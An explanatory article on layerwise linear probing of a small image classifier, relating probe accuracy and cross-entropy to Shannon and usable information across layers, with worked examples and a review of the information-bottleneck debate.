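# How information about a class label changes across the layers of a small image classifier, and what layerwise probing can tell apart

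## A small image classifier and the probes that read its layers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it. A binary classifier has only two labels, such as 1 if the picture shows a lion and 0 if it doesn't. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it outputs for an image is its representation of that image.

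Researchers can study these lists with layerwise probing. They take a trained network, pick a layer, and train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict the label from that layer's representation alone, without changing the network. They repeat this at every layer and plot the probes' scores against depth to get a layer curve. People usually read a rising curve as a sign that the label gets easier to extract as the picture moves through the network. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Small networks with two classes are a likely place to find one, since an easy task leaves the scores little room to rise.

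### A network small enough to check by hand

Most published probing results come from large networks, from tasks with ten or a thousand classes, or from language models. A small hypothetical network, called the example network here, keeps the arithmetic manageable. It needs only four operations, all standard.

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. Each filter produces one map of responses, so eight filters produce eight. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Max pooling divides each map into 2×2 squares and keeps the largest number in each, which halves the map's height and width. Pooling has no weights to learn, and Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Image Classification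 with CNNs*, note that it makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the picture. A dense layer computes weighted sums of all the numbers it receives, usually followed by a ReLU.

Depth would be useless without a nonlinear function such as the ReLU between layers. Scardapane's textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives a short proof. If one layer computes W₁x + b₁ and the next multiplies that by W₂ and adds b₂, the result is (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which a single layer could have computed.

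The example network takes a 32×32 greyscale image, or 1,024 values. Its first convolution pads the image with zeros and applies 8 filters of 5×5 weights, so each filter's output map stays 32×32. After a ReLU and pooling, 8 maps of 16×16 remain, or 2,048 values. A second convolution with 16 filters, also followed by a ReLU and pooling, leaves 16 maps of 8×8, or 1,024 values. A dense layer with a ReLU reduces these to 32 values, and a final weighted sum combines them into one output.

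| Representation | Shape | Numbers per image | Part of the picture behind each number | Adjustable numbers in a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32×32 | 1,024 | 1 pixel | 1,025 |
| Early | 8 maps of 16×16 | 2,048 | 6×6 pixels | 2,049 |
| Middle | 16 maps of 8×8 | 1,024 | 16×16 pixels | 1,025 |
| Late | 32 values | 32 | the whole picture | 33 |

The early representation is twice as long as the picture, and the late one is 1/64 as long as the early one. The three also differ in how much of the picture each number depends on. Each number in the early representation can depend on at most a 6×6 patch, so if recognising a lion requires both a mane and a tail, no early number can depend on both unless they sit within that patch.

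The network passes its output z through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result p is the network's estimate of the probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts the network's roughly 36,000 weights to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability on the correct label shrinks. This is the usual approach for such networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the same elements in a much larger network, which sorted 224×224-pixel colour photographs into a thousand classes.

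### Fitting a probe to each layer

Suppose an experimenter has 3,000 more pictures that were not used to train the network, half with label 1 and half with label 0. She uses 2,000 to train each probe and 1,000 to test it, with the labels balanced in both sets.

1. Freeze the network, so that none of its weights can change.
2. Run every picture through it once and store the early, middle and late representations along with the label.
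3. For each layer separately, fit a logistic probe p = σ(w·h + b) to the 2,000 training pictures. Here h is the representation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant.
4. Compute p for the 1,000 test pictures and score the results.
5. Plot the scores against depth.

The linear probe in step 3 applies a logistic function to w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. The boundary between its two predictions is the flat surface w·h + b = 0, where p = 0.5. Probes with hidden layers can have curved boundaries, and their results can differ from a linear probe's.

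Two scores are in common use. Accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the probe's answer (1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 0) matches the label. With balanced labels, a probe that ignores the picture gets 50%. Cross-entropy takes the probabilities into account as well. For N test pictures with labels y it is

−(1/N) Σ [ y log₂ p + (1 − y) log₂(1 − p) ],

which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the answer in bits. (Most software uses natural logarithms, and dividing its figure by 0.693 converts it.) A probe that always outputs 0.5 scores exactly 1 bit. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label costs 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.01 on the correct label costs 6.6.

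Probes with the same accuracy can have different cross-entropy. Suppose three probes are each right on 900 of the 1,000 test pictures. The first always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.6, and its cross-entropy is 0.80 bits. The second always gives 0.9, which matches how often it is right, and its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits. The third always gives 0.99, and its cross-entropy is 0.68 bits, because on each of its hundred mistakes it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. An experimenter who reports only accuracy can therefore miss differences between layers that appear in the probabilities.

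The network is frozen while the probes train so that their losses don't change its weights. Training computes a gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and carries that computation backwards from the output through every layer. If the probes' gradients ran back into the network, the first filters would drift towards whatever lowered the early probe's loss, and the scores would describe a different network, one trained with three extra objectives. Some networks are deliberately trained with extra classifiers like this. Inception v3, a large image classifier, has an auxiliary branch partway up that predicts the classes and looks like a probe on a diagram, but its loss also trains the layers below it.

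Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the method for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, suggest two ways to keep a probe's training from changing the network: blocking the gradient in software or keeping the probe's parameters separate from the network's. They use the diode symbol from circuit diagrams to mark a connection that carries values forward but no gradient back. For a finished network, storing the representations first also prevents the problem, and it is faster. With ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, they could run about 100 pictures per second through the model but read 6,000 stored representations per second from disk.

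### Why a linear probe has no unlucky runs

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, which roughly means that the loss is shaped like a single bowl. Let z = w·h + b. With natural logarithms, the loss on one picture is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) if the label is 1 and log(1 + eᶻ) if it is 0. The second derivative of both with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is never negative, so both curves bend upwards everywhere. Since z depends linearly on w and b, the loss bends upwards or runs straight in every direction the weights can move. Adding up the losses on all the pictures preserves this. Any minimum is therefore the global one, as lecture notes from Duke point out.

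Linear probes are appealing for comparing layers largely because their loss is convex. Two experimenters who fit a linear probe to the same stored activations under the same settings should get the same loss, apart from differences in how long they ran the optimiser. A network with a hidden layer has a non-convex loss, so two training runs from different random starts can end in different places. If the probes had this problem, a dip in the layer curve might only reflect a bad run at that layer.

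If a flat boundary divides the training pictures without error, the loss has no minimum. Larger weights always push the probabilities nearer to 0 and 1 and lower the loss a little further, so the weights grow without limit. In tests on language models, *RAPTOR* (2026) found a boundary with zero training errors in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. In the example network, such a boundary is most likely at the early layer, where the probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers for 2,000 training pictures. The standard remedy, given in Jamieson's lecture slides (2018), is to add a penalty on large weights. The experimenter should choose the strength of the penalty using part of the training pictures, never the test pictures.

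Scale is another such choice. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that the spread of the stored numbers can differ substantially from layer to layer, which may make some probes harder to fit than others. Its remedy was to standardise each number before fitting, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Standardising changes which boundary a penalised probe finds, because the penalty depends on the size of the weights, though it can't change whether a flat boundary exists. The same treatment should therefore apply at every layer.

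### Where the method came from

Researchers fitted simple classifiers to frozen layers before the word "probe" caught on. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2013 to measure how useful each layer of their network was for images from other datasets. On Caltech-101, a set of about a hundred object categories, a linear classifier reached 44.8% accuracy on the first layer, 76.6% on the fourth, 86.2% on the fifth and 85.5% on the seventh. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the first such studies in language research to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical properties from the vectors that represent words.

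Alain and Bengio turned the idea into a general tool. They compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Like a thermometer, a probe can have adjustable parts as long as it doesn't change what it measures. Based on later evidence, I think the comparison is limited, because two good probes of different kinds can disagree about the same layer, while two good thermometers in the same room would agree.

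The network in Alain and Bengio's paper closest to the example network sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, with two convolutional layers followed by two dense ones. They put a probe before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step. Before training, when the weights were still random, the probes' test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% deeper in the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at every step except for a small kink at the first dense layer, just before its ReLU.

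Before its ReLU, a dense layer only computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. A linear probe on those sums can't compute anything that a linear probe on the previous layer couldn't. In *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about their measure of linear separability, which is how well one flat boundary can divide the classes. A layer of weighted sums doesn't change this measure if the layer never maps two different inputs to the same output. So in the example network, any gain in linear separability has to come from the ReLUs and the pooling.

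On ResNet-50, with a thousand classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last probed layer. Alain and Bengio found this regularity surprising, since training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. Later work shows that probe accuracy does not always keep rising with depth. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to an early, a middle and a deep layer of several large vision models. Accuracy was highest at the deep layer for most of the models, but at the middle layer for iGPT, which was trained to generate images.

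### What equal scores might mean

Suppose that the early, middle and late probes of the example network all reach 97%. These equal accuracies would not by themselves show that the later layers add nothing to what the first convolution did, though some descriptions of the method encourage that conclusion. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-III* (2026) describes probe accuracy as a measure of how much class-discriminative information a representation already encodes, which would imply that all three layers encode the same amount.

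Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) point out in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe's capacity as well as the information in the representation, and that researchers still disagree about how to handle this. In Belinkov's formal definition, the score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. When the scores come from three layers of one network, the network and its training data are the same, but the probes are not quite the same, because the early probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers and the late probe has 33.

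There is also evidence that layers can differ where the accuracy curve is flat. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared linear probes with a clustering method on ResNet152, a larger relative of ResNet-50. Once the probes' accuracy levelled off, it was the same for every layer through to the output, and the probes could not easily recover what the clustering had shown about those layers.

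The word "information" is ambiguous here too, because no layer can hold more information about the label than the picture did, yet probes often do better on deeper layers. If the early, middle and late probes score alike, do the three layers carry the same information about the label, and in what sense?

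## Why no layer can know more about the label than the image does

If the example network classifies well, its early, middle and late layers must carry nearly the same amount of Shannon information about the label, even if the probes score differently. This follows from one short theorem and some arithmetic.

### One bit for a yes-or-no label

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a quantity before seeing it. For a label Y it is

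H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. With two labels, one of which has probability q, this becomes the binary entropy function, h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). Its highest value is h(0.5) = 1, so a balanced yes-or-no label has 1 bit of entropy. If only one picture in ten shows a lion, the entropy is h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, because a guess of "no lion" is already right nine times in ten.

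Now let T be a layer's representation. The conditional entropy H(Y|T) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once someone has seen T. The mutual information is the difference:

I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T).

A layer's Shannon label information is the amount by which knowing the layer's output reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose the output were a single binary number that matched a balanced binary label on 90% of images, with equal accuracy for both classes. The label has 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, and h(0.1) = 0.47 bits would remain once the number was known, so the number would provide 0.53 bits of information about the label.

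Mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to read the label out of T. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, stress that it stays the same under any reversible transformation. Shuffling the pixels of every picture by one fixed rule, or encrypting every file with one fixed key, would not change the information about the lion.

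### The lion in the hex dump

Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a classifier that detects lions in pictures of the savannah. Each picture contains at most one bit of information about the label, which is whether a lion is present. They print one picture twice, first as a hex dump (the raw bytes of the file written out as text) and then as a photograph. A computer can produce the photograph from the dump, so the dump must contain at least as much information about the lion. But a person would spot the lion quickly only in the photograph.

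The theorem behind the example is the data processing inequality. It applies to a chain Y → X → T, in which T depends on the picture X, perhaps with some random noise, and has no other access to the label Y. In that case I(T;Y) can't exceed I(X;Y). Applied layer after layer, it gives

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ I(T₃;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y),

where T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the early, middle and late representations and Ŷ is the network's yes-or-no answer.

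The proof takes a few lines. The information that two successive layers jointly hold about the label can be split in two ways:

I(T₁;Y) + I(T₂;Y|T₁) = I(T₂;Y) + I(T₁;Y|T₂).

Anyone who has T₁ can compute T₂, so T₂ adds no information about Y and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(T₁;Y) is at least as large as I(T₂;Y). That last term is exactly the information about the label lost at the second layer.

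A ReLU can cause such a loss. If a layer's only useful number is −3 on lion pictures and −1 on all others, the ReLU turns both into zero, and no later layer can recover the difference.

Probes can still do better on later layers. Suppose a layer outputs a number v that is 1 on half of the lion pictures, 3 on the other half, and 2 on all other pictures. A linear probe can set only one threshold on v, so it classifies at most 75% of a balanced set correctly. If the next layer computes ReLU(v − 2) + ReLU(2 − v), it outputs 1 for every lion and 0 for everything else, and a probe gets 100%. Both layers hold exactly 1 bit about the label. Alain and Bengio, whose probe accuracy also rose with depth, concluded that networks produce computationally useful representations and that Shannon information doesn't measure this usefulness.

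### How far apart the layers can be

The inequality sets a ceiling for each layer. The accuracy of the network's own output sets a floor.

Suppose the output is right on 98% of pictures and the two labels are equally common. Given the network's answer Ŷ, finding out the true label Y is the same as finding out whether the answer is wrong. An error with probability 0.02 has entropy h(0.02) ≈ 0.14 bits, and knowing the answer cannot increase that. So H(Y|Ŷ) is at most 0.14 bits, and the answer contains at least 1 − h(0.02) ≈ 0.86 bits about the label. Every earlier layer must contain at least as much, and none can contain more than 1 bit, so the layers can differ by at most about 0.14 bits.

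| Accuracy of the network's output | Least label information in any layer | Largest possible difference between layers |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 98% | 0.86 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |

If the network reaches 98% accuracy but a linear probe on the early layer reaches 80%, the probe's answers alone guarantee only 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28 bits of label information. The early layer must still hold at least 0.86 bits, because the network computes its output from that layer. The layer contains the information the probe misses, but in a form that a single flat boundary can't pick up. A curve that climbs from 80% to 98% across the layers therefore tracks how much label information the probe can use, which depends on the kind of probe.

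The floor is a special case of Fano's inequality. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, gives a version for any number of equally likely classes. (The plus sign before the entropy term in his formula should be a minus. As printed, the formula gives a minimum of 1.12 bits for a two-class network that is 98% accurate, but two equally likely classes carry only 1 bit.) He also warns that a layer can hold all the label information while the network classifies poorly, because the later layers can't extract it.

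### What the argument assumes

The information that a given accuracy guarantees depends on how balanced the labels are. If one picture in ten shows a lion, a network that always answers "no lion" is right 90% of the time, but its answer contains no information about the label. In general, the minimum information for a given error rate is H(Y) − h(error rate), which here is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 bits.

The ceiling may also be lower than 1 bit, because some pictures are too blurred for anyone to determine the label from the pixels. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (Armano, 2025) treats the resulting uncertainty, H(Y|X), as a lack of information that no later processing can make up. This uncertainty lowers the ceiling but not the floor, so the amounts of label information in the layers must be even closer together.

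The calculation uses the accuracy on the whole population of pictures, which an experimenter can only estimate. Getting 20 of 1,000 test pictures wrong is consistent with a true error rate of roughly 1.3% to 3.1%. At 3.1%, the floor is 0.80 bits.

Sampling distorts the result much more if the experimenter computes the information directly from the test pictures. A thousand different pictures will usually have a thousand different representations, so within that sample each representation identifies its picture and therefore its label. The calculation then gives the maximum, 1 bit, at every layer, and it would do so even if she had assigned the labels at random. Geiger notes that information about the picture, computed the same way, equals the logarithm of the number of pictures, about 10 bits for 1,000 pictures, and that for most networks training doesn't change it.

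Grouping similar representations avoids this only if there are few groups. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) calculates how many samples the usual counting method needs when every hidden number is either 0 or 1. About 10,000 pictures are enough for a layer of ten such numbers. By the same rule, the late layer of the example network would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ pictures, even if each of its 32 numbers could only be 0 or 1. A layer that uses few of its possible patterns would need fewer, but the experimenter can't know in advance whether a layer does this. For a network this size, the output's accuracy is a much better guide to the label information in each layer than any direct estimate.

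The chain also requires that each layer receive only the previous layer's output. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 don't meet this condition inside their blocks, because a skip connection carries the block's input x around the inner layers and adds it to their result r(x). If r(x) is zero for every picture, the last inner layer holds 0 bits about the label, while the block's output is x and keeps all the label information in the input. So a layer inside a block can hold less label information than a later one, and the 0.86-bit floor doesn't apply to it. The floor does apply to the outputs of whole blocks, since x + r(x) depends only on x. Alain and Bengio put their ResNet-50 probes at these additions. The example network has no skip connections, so the chain holds at all its layers.

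This limit still holds when there is noise inside the network, provided the noise doesn't depend on the label. Geiger points out that the ordering of the layers holds for both random and deterministic networks. But the difference between the two matters for information about the image.

### How much of the picture survives

A 32×32 greyscale picture with 256 shades takes 8,192 bits to store, and its label accounts for at most one of those bits. Armano divides the content of a representation into a part relevant to the label, I(T;Y), and an irrelevant part, H(T|Y). A layer could discard nearly all of the irrelevant part without losing any information about the label.

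Spiridonov and colleagues measured a related kind of loss in nine large networks trained on ImageNet photographs. For each convolutional layer, they took one filter-sized patch of the layer's input from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output at that position. They then tested the decoder on 8,000 other images and scored it by R², the share of the variation between patches that it recovers. Among layers with filters larger than 1×1, the score started near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

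Since the patches come from each layer's own input, a low R² at the tenth layer means that a linear decoder can't recover much of the ninth layer's output. This R² doesn't measure how much of the original photograph is left, and it is computed without the labels.

Training also seems to explain little of the fall. The team repeated the test on the same patches with random weights in the probed layer, using the nine networks and four others trained on smaller pictures. In 10 of the 13 networks, the trained weights preserved less than the random ones on average across layers, but the gaps were small, from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in one version of ResNet18. The number of directions in which a layer's input patches vary, relative to its number of filters, was a better predictor. Four layers of ResNet-50 have the same patch size and number of filters, but they scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38.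 The layer that scored 0.85 was the one whose patches varied in the fewest directions.

R² is not a stand-in for Shannon information either. The team built simplified models of four ResNet18 layers in which they could calculate both quantities exactly. In 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, the filters with the higher R² held less information about the patch. R² gives most weight to the directions in which patches vary a lot, while mutual information also reflects small differences.

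Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, come closer to measuring what is left of the image, because they trained decoders to reconstruct it from a network's layers. They used several networks and datasets of 32×32 images. Reconstructions were better from layers nearer the input. Near the output, the reconstruction error stayed level early in training, then fell, then rose again while the classifier's accuracy was still improving. That late rise resembles the compression phase that researchers had debated since 2017.

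### The information-plane dispute

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby started the argument with a task even smaller than the example network's. It had twelve binary inputs, which gave 4,096 possible patterns. The yes-or-no label was nearly balanced, and the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about it. They trained small networks of dense layers with the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins and counted the results. They plotted each layer as a point on what they called the information plane, with information about the input on one axis and information about the label on the other.

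Across 50 networks with different random starts, the layers' information about the label rose for a few hundred passes through the data, then their information about the input fell for thousands more. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep networks.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) replaced tanh with ReLU and found no compression in the hidden layers. They traced the original result to the binning of outputs. As weights grow during training, more tanh outputs come close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two outermost bins. In their model of a single tanh neuron, the binned information first rises with the weight and then falls towards 1 bit. The true information is infinite throughout, because different inputs still give different outputs.

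During the paper's public review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a reply titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", which presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained what the bins had been measuring in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. In a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, different inputs almost always keep different representations. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, every layer therefore holds 12 bits about the input throughout training, and no compression takes place. The binned figure changes because the geometry of the representations changes, with pictures of the same class moving closer together and starting to share bins.

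In 2020 Geiger listed twenty sets of experiments, of which six had found compression, five had not, and nine had mixed results. He concluded that plots made with different estimators can't confirm or contradict each other, even when their axes have the same names. Some of the estimates were wrong by Fano's inequality. One group had reported about 1 bit of label information in the last layer of a network that recognised ten handwritten digits with 96.93% accuracy, but that accuracy requires about 3 bits.

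Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, avoided estimation by training networks in which each neuron could take at most 256 values, so that they could count the states exactly. They returned to the 4,096-pattern task, where the data set is the whole population. They found no compression in hidden ReLU layers, and with tanh they found it only in the last hidden layer. They also tried the older method of binning after training, and with 30 bins the ReLU network's label information seemed to increase from one layer to a later one, which the data processing inequality rules out. On handwritten digits, compression appeared when they passed the image through a layer of two neurons. In wider networks, including a convolutional one, almost no information was lost between layers.

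Later work has not confirmed the original claim. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression in a small noisy classifier, and the number of phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) reran the small binary task with five activation functions, and the standard binned measure showed compression only for tanh. They also proposed a measure based on how much the inputs reveal jointly beyond what they reveal separately. It fell during training for all five functions, but that doesn't show whether Shannon information fell too.

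Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with on-off neurons, whose information about the input is finite and can be estimated in narrow layers. Compression was common, but its link with accuracy on new data depended on the task and the architecture. The rank correlation between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy ranged from −0.76 to +0.86. On the 4,096-pattern task, this correlation was positive in all four hidden layers, so networks with more compressed layers tended to do worse, although two of those layers were too wide for reliable estimates. One explanation they offer is that a layer can lose information about its input by dropping either irrelevant detail or what the label depends on.

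## Label information that a linear probe can use

Encrypting every picture with one fixed key would preserve all the Shannon information about the class labels, but a linear probe could no longer find it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use a similar case in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* to argue for a second kind of information, usable information, which depends on how much computation the observer can do. Decrypting a file increases its usable information, and a neural network layer can also increase usable information, which is why probes can do better on deeper layers.

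### Information relative to a family of probes

The definition starts with a family of allowed probes, written V. For a linear probe, V contains every logistic probe p = σ(w·h + b), one for each choice of w and b. The usable label information in a representation T is

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|T).

H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest average cross-entropy over the whole population that any probe in the family can reach without T as input, and H_V(Y|T) is the lowest with T as input. Without an input, a logistic probe can only output a constant probability, and its cross-entropy is lowest when that constant is the share of pictures with label 1. With balanced labels, this minimum is 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 bit minus the cross-entropy of the best probe that takes T as input. If that probe's cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, the layer has 0.53 bits of usable information.

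If a probe in the family can output some prediction, the family must also contain a probe that outputs that prediction for every picture. Xu and colleagues call this condition optional ignorance, and it ensures that usable information is never negative. Logistic probes satisfy it because setting w to zero makes the output the same for every picture.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. A smaller family can't reach a lower cross-entropy than a larger one that includes it, so H_V(Y|T) is at least H(Y|T). If the family can also output the class frequencies, the first term is H(Y), and usable information can't exceed Shannon information. This limit can fail if the family can't output those frequencies. For example, if the probes could only output 0.01 or 0.99, their best cross-entropy on a balanced label would be 3.3 bits without the representation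 and 0.01 bits with a representation that revealed the label. A one-bit label would then appear to have 3.3 usable bits. Logistic probes avoid this problem because the constant b can produce any probability between 0 and 1.

Spiridonov and colleagues used R² to measure how well a linear decoder recovers image patches, and that score also fits this definition. Xu and colleagues show that if V contains linear predictions with fixed Gaussian noise, usable information equals R² times the total variance of the decoder's target. This helps explain why R² and Shannon information could rank the same filters differently.

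Usable information can rise with depth because the proof of the data processing inequality assumes that anyone who has T₁ can compute T₂, and a linear probe on T₁ generally can't do this if there is a ReLU between the two layers. For a probe on T₂, the network has already done that computation. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, likewise notes that a new feature adds no information but can make existing information easier to use.

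In the example network, the output is a logistic probe on the late layer, since it applies σ to a weighted sum of that layer's 32 numbers. If the output's cross-entropy on new pictures is 0.2 bits and the labels are balanced, the late layer has at least 0.8 usable bits. This reasoning doesn't apply to the early layer, which may hold nearly 1 bit of Shannon information but almost none that a linear probe can use.

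In practice, an experimenter estimates the usable information by fitting a probe to the training pictures and subtracting its cross-entropy on the test pictures from H(Y). This tends to give an underestimate, because the fitted probe is rarely the best one in the family. The estimate can be negative. A probe that is right on 85% of the test pictures but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 has a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits, so if H(Y) is 1 bit, the estimate is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 bits.

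Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error when the information is estimated from the same pictures used to fit the probe. For typical families, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pictures. They present this as an advantage over Shannon information, which is hard to estimate from long lists of numbers. But the bound is weak for a one-bit label, because with 2,000 pictures, probabilities kept between 0.01 and 0.99, and 90% confidence, one of its two terms is already 0.73 bits.

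### Three points on a line

Subtracting 2 from the values 1, 2 and 3 in the lion example makes the calculation easier. Suppose a layer outputs a single number x, which is 0 for every class 0 picture, −1 for half of the class 1 pictures and +1 for the other half. If the two classes are equally common, x carries 1 bit of Shannon information about the label, because x determines the label.

A logistic probe computes z = wx + b. On class 0 pictures z is always b, so w doesn't affect the loss. On class 1 pictures z is b + w half the time and b − w the other half. The loss for label 1 is a convex function of z, so its average over those two points is higher than the loss at b unless w is 0. The best w is therefore 0, and the best b is then also 0. With these values the probe outputs 0.5 for every picture, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the usable information is 0 bits.

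A single threshold still reaches 75% accuracy, the same as in the lion example. For instance, a threshold between 0 and 1 misclassifies only the pictures at −1.

A probe can therefore have high loss despite fairly high accuracy before the network has applied any ReLU. The logistic probe with w = 10 and b = −5 has its threshold at 0.5 and classifies 75% of the pictures correctly. But at x = −1 it gives the correct label a probability of about one in three million, so its average cross-entropy is 5.4 bits, far worse than guessing.

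The disagreement can also appear in a probe fitted in the ordinary way. Suppose that, by chance, 510 of the 1,000 class 1 training pictures fall at +1 and 490 at −1. The fitted values are then roughly w = 0.04 and b = −0.0004. The probe outputs 0.51 at +1, 0.49 at −1 and very slightly less than 0.5 at 0. It classifies 75% of new pictures correctly, but its cross-entropy is 1.000 bits. If the surplus were at −1 instead, w would change sign and both scores would stay the same. An accuracy of 75% on balanced labels implies at least 0.19 bits of Shannon information, but a logistic probe may not be able to use any of it.

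If the next layer computes the weighted sums x and −x and applies a ReLU to each, class 0 moves to (0, 0) and the two halves of class 1 move to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinates sum to 0 for class 0 and to 1 for class 1, so a straight line separates the classes. A logistic probe with both weights equal to 10 and a constant of −5 has a cross-entropy of 0.01 bits. Scaling up the weights and constant together brings the cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

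| Representation | Shannon label information | Usable by a logistic probe | Best accuracy of one flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |
| x and −x | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |
| ReLU(x) only | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The third row shows a layer with only one of the two ReLUs. This layer merges the pictures at −1 with class 0, which destroys 0.69 bits of Shannon information. But the probe can use all the information that is left, because the layer's output has only two possible values and the probe can match the share of each label at both. Usable information rises despite the loss, and accuracy doesn't change.

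### What weighted sums and ReLUs do to separability

The second row of the table is an instance of a general rule. A convolution or dense layer, before its ReLU, computes Mh + c for some matrix M and constants c. This is an affine map. A linear probe on the result, with weights v, computes

v·(Mh + c) + b = (Mᵀv)·h + (v·c + b),

so it is also a linear probe on h, with weights Mᵀv. The affine map can't make any new linear probe possible.

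An affine map from h to Mh + c can make some linear probes impossible. Every linear probe on h has an equivalent on Mh + c only if every weight vector w can be written as Mᵀv for some v. This holds when M is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output, which requires at least as many output dimensions as input dimensions. The best accuracy and the usable information are then the same before and after the map.

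In the example network, the first convolution turns 1,024 numbers into 8,192 before pooling and the second turns 2,048 into 4,096, so both can be injective. The dense layer turns 1,024 numbers into 32, so it can't be injective.

Wei and colleagues prove the rule for a measure of separability that treats the two classes differently. They choose a target class A and a competing class B, and consider every flat boundary that keeps all of A on one side. The measure is

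s(A, B) = 1 − (fewest pictures of B on A's side) / (number of pictures in A).

The measure s equals 1 when a flat boundary separates the classes completely, and it is negative when the pictures of B that can't be kept off the target's side outnumber the target class. In the three-point example with 50 pictures in each class, s is 0.5 if class 0 is the target, because 25 pictures of class 1 remain on its side. If class 1 is the target, all 50 pictures of class 0 remain and s is 0. The measure never exceeds the best accuracy of a flat boundary, and the two are equal only when the classes separate completely.

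Their invariance theorem, that an affine map leaves s unchanged, requires the map to be injective. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, state a similar theorem for any weight matrix, but it fails for a matrix of zeros, which sends every picture to the same point and removes all separability.

A ReLU can increase or decrease linear separability, and the decrease can happen without any loss of Shannon information. Suppose class 1 is equally often at (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and class 0 is always at (1, 1). The coordinates add up to 1 for class 1 and to 2 for class 0, so a straight line separates the classes and a logistic probe can use the full bit of label information. The ReLU moves the class 1 points to (2, 0) and (0, 2) and leaves class 0 at (1, 1), exactly halfway between them. As in the three-point example, the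 representation still determines the label, but a logistic probe can use none of that information.

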